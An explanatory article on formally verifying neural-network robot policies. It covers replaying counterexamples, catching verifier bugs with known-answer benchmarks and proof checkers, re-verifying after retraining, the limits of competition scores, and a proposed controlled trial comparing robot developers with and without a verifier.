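When a solver returns a counterexample, the developer should first run that input through the exported network. In the 2025 competition, some tools reported counterexamples without the network's output, or with an output that differed from the one calculated by the standard program for running ONNX files. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them all. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a counterexample found with exact arithmetic may no longer be one when the network runs with rounded arithmetic.

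The next test is to run the robot's own software, starting from the raw sensor message. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), which by convention reports a lidar reading beyond the sensor's range as infinity. The robot's software has to replace that infinity with a finite number before the network can use the reading. A replay that starts with the scaled inputs would miss a mistake in this step.

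Finally, the developer needs a simulator scene that produces the counterexample. For the Turtlebot, this could mean placing a post at the right distance along each beam, but for the racing drone it may be impossible. Nine of its policy's 31 inputs form a rotation matrix for the drone's orientation. If the property allows each of these numbers to vary separately between −1 and 1, the solver may set all nine to zero, which is not a valid orientation. The developer then has to add conditions that exclude impossible inputs and run the solver again, but the exact conditions for a rotation matrix involve products of the inputs, which many solvers can't handle.

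### When the verifier is wrong

Developers can check a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but they usually have to trust a proof. Likewise, the competition's organisers can tell that a tool has wrongly claimed a property holds if another tool produces a valid counterexample, but not if every tool makes the same mistake.

Two benchmarks can reveal bugs in verification tools by using instances with known answers. SAT ReLU contains 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that do not. SoundnessBench contains only properties that fail, but its designers made the counterexamples hard to find with ordinary attacks. A tool that reports a proof on SoundnessBench probably has a bug. A tool that passes both benchmarks may still have bugs they did not detect.

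A safer method is to have the verifier write down its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron network in the first section, the proof could list the two cases, x at least 0.5 and x below 0.5, and the contradiction each leads to. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that each contradiction follows from the network and the property. It doesn't have to find the cases itself. A larger proof may have many cases, but the checker can still confirm each contradiction by adding up inequalities.

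Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, including ReLU. Its own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could still cause a mistake. Another checker, written in Imandra, a language designed for formal proofs, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly.

If a developer uses verification to find faults, an occasional wrong proof means a missed fault, which testing may still find. A wrong proof matters much more if the developer relied on it to leave out a safety device. Even a perfect checker covers only the exported network and the written property, so it wouldn't detect a missing scaling step.

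### After each retraining

A retrained policy needs a new proof. Vehicle can detect an outdated proof because it stores a hash, a short code calculated from the network file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and Agda rejects the old result. Rerunning the same training script doesn't reliably recreate a verified network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9 per cent.

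Repeating the quick checks is practical for small policies. The Turtlebot's one-step queries usually took seconds, so a developer could run them after every training session and save the twelve-step queries, which took hours, for policies that might be deployed on the robot. If retraining changes the mean and variance used to scale the observations, the developer also has to update the numbers in every property.

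Developers may be able to reuse some of the work of verifying a network after they change it. In 2023 Ugare and colleagues presented IVAN, which stores how a verifier split the problem for the old network and starts from those splits for the new one. On ACAS Xu networks, it was on average 3.8 times as fast as starting again.

VNN-LIB 2.0 supports a different approach, reusing an old proof after the network changes, because its properties can relate two networks with the same structure but different weights. Suppose a proof about the old policy shows that, near an obstacle, some other action always scores at least 0.3 higher than "forward". If a verifier can show that retraining changed every score by less than 0.15 in those situations, then another action still scores higher than "forward", and the old result holds for the new policy. This should work best after small changes, such as storing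 the weights at lower precision. DRL training can change a policy so much that checking the new network directly takes less time.

### What a solver's score leaves out

Competitions start timing the solver only after somebody has exported the network, written the property and perhaps simplified the problem. In the benchmark on computer systems, for example, the original database index used a tree of several networks. The benchmark's designers replaced the tree with one larger network because the tree was inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show how much work verifying the original system would take.

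The score also doesn't reflect whether a property matters. A solver earns the same ten points whether it rules out a collision or a harmless change in steering. In the CROP experiments, obeying the written rules was a poor guide to avoiding collisions. The score can't show whether a physical robot would ever encounter the counterexamples, either. In the 2025 talk *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, Taylor Johnson, who helps organise the competition, asks whether the field's progress has been useful so far.

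Evaluation is even less developed for whole runs. Marzari and colleagues found no standard DRL benchmarks for them, and their own tool comparison covers only single decisions by fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. ARCH-COMP comes closest to providing them, but its report describes few of the controllers as trained by reinforcement learning.

A benchmark for robot developers should include the policy with its scaling and clipping, a model of the motion and sensors with stated error limits, and a property to verify, stated in physical units. It should also include recordings of the same policy on hardware, especially of failed runs. The racing-car study of 2020 produced most of these and would be a good starting point. Its missing lidar readings would also test whether a tool can handle realistic sensor faults.

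### A trial with developers

The trial proposed here is a synthesis. It combines parts of earlier studies, none of which compared developers with and without a verifier.

Two groups of robot developers would receive the same trained policies, simulator, robot and plain-language requirement, such as "reach the target without hitting anything". Both groups could test, retrain and use a strong falsification program, but only one would also have a verifier. Everyone would have the same working hours and computing budget, so time spent on ONNX files would leave less time for testing. Each developer would then submit one policy. Testers who did not know the developer's group would run it on the robot and count both collisions and arrivals, because a robot could avoid collisions by never moving.

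The falsification program should be stronger than the single gradient attack in the Turtlebot study. It should start from many random inputs, search through whole simulated runs and learn from earlier failures. Otherwise, the verifier might perform better only because the falsification program was weak.

The organisers should choose the physical test scenes in advance and hide them from both groups. Using the verifier's counterexamples as test scenes would favour the group that had seen them.

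Such a trial would need many participants. Suppose policies collide in 10 per cent of runs in the group without a verifier and 5 per cent in the group with one. If runs were independent, about 435 per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But runs of the same policy tend to have similar results. If their correlation were 0.1 and each policy were run 22 times, the trial would need about 62 developers in each group. At five minutes each, the runs would take about 227 hours, which is manageable, but recruiting 124 developers would be difficult.

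A smaller study, without developers, could come first. Amir and colleagues found 28 Turtlebot policies that passed all three collision checks, and they published their code and benchmarks. Another laboratory could test whether verification results predict collisions on the robot by comparing such policies with 28 that failed the checks but had the same training algorithm and similar success rates in simulation. Running each policy 20 times would give 560 runs per group. If the results don't predict collisions, there is little reason to run the larger trial with the same properties.

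| Part of the trial | What earlier studies did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same policies for each method | Amir and colleagues checked 780 policies with a verifier and a gradient attack | A strong falsification program with the same budget |
| Hardware failures | The racing-car team drove ten controllers with a proof and two without | Enough controllers without a proof |
| Developers' opinions | Eight ANYbotics engineers rated a falsification program | A comparison group, and a verifier |
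| Developers' time | None of these studies measured it | Hours spent on export, properties and replay |

If the group with the verifier did worse, the reason could be the solver or the work needed to use it. Giving a third group the verifier with an already exported network and finished properties could help separate these causes. If this group did well and the ordinary verifier group did not, better export tools and specifications would probably help more than a faster solver.

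Supporters of verification could object that the trial misses the failures against which proofs are most valuable, because those are too rare to appear in a few hundred runs. Detecting a drop in the collision rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would take about 4,700 runs per group, even if the runs were independent. The organisers could look for rarer failures by running the submitted policies millions of times in a simulator, but the results would depend on how accurate the simulator is.
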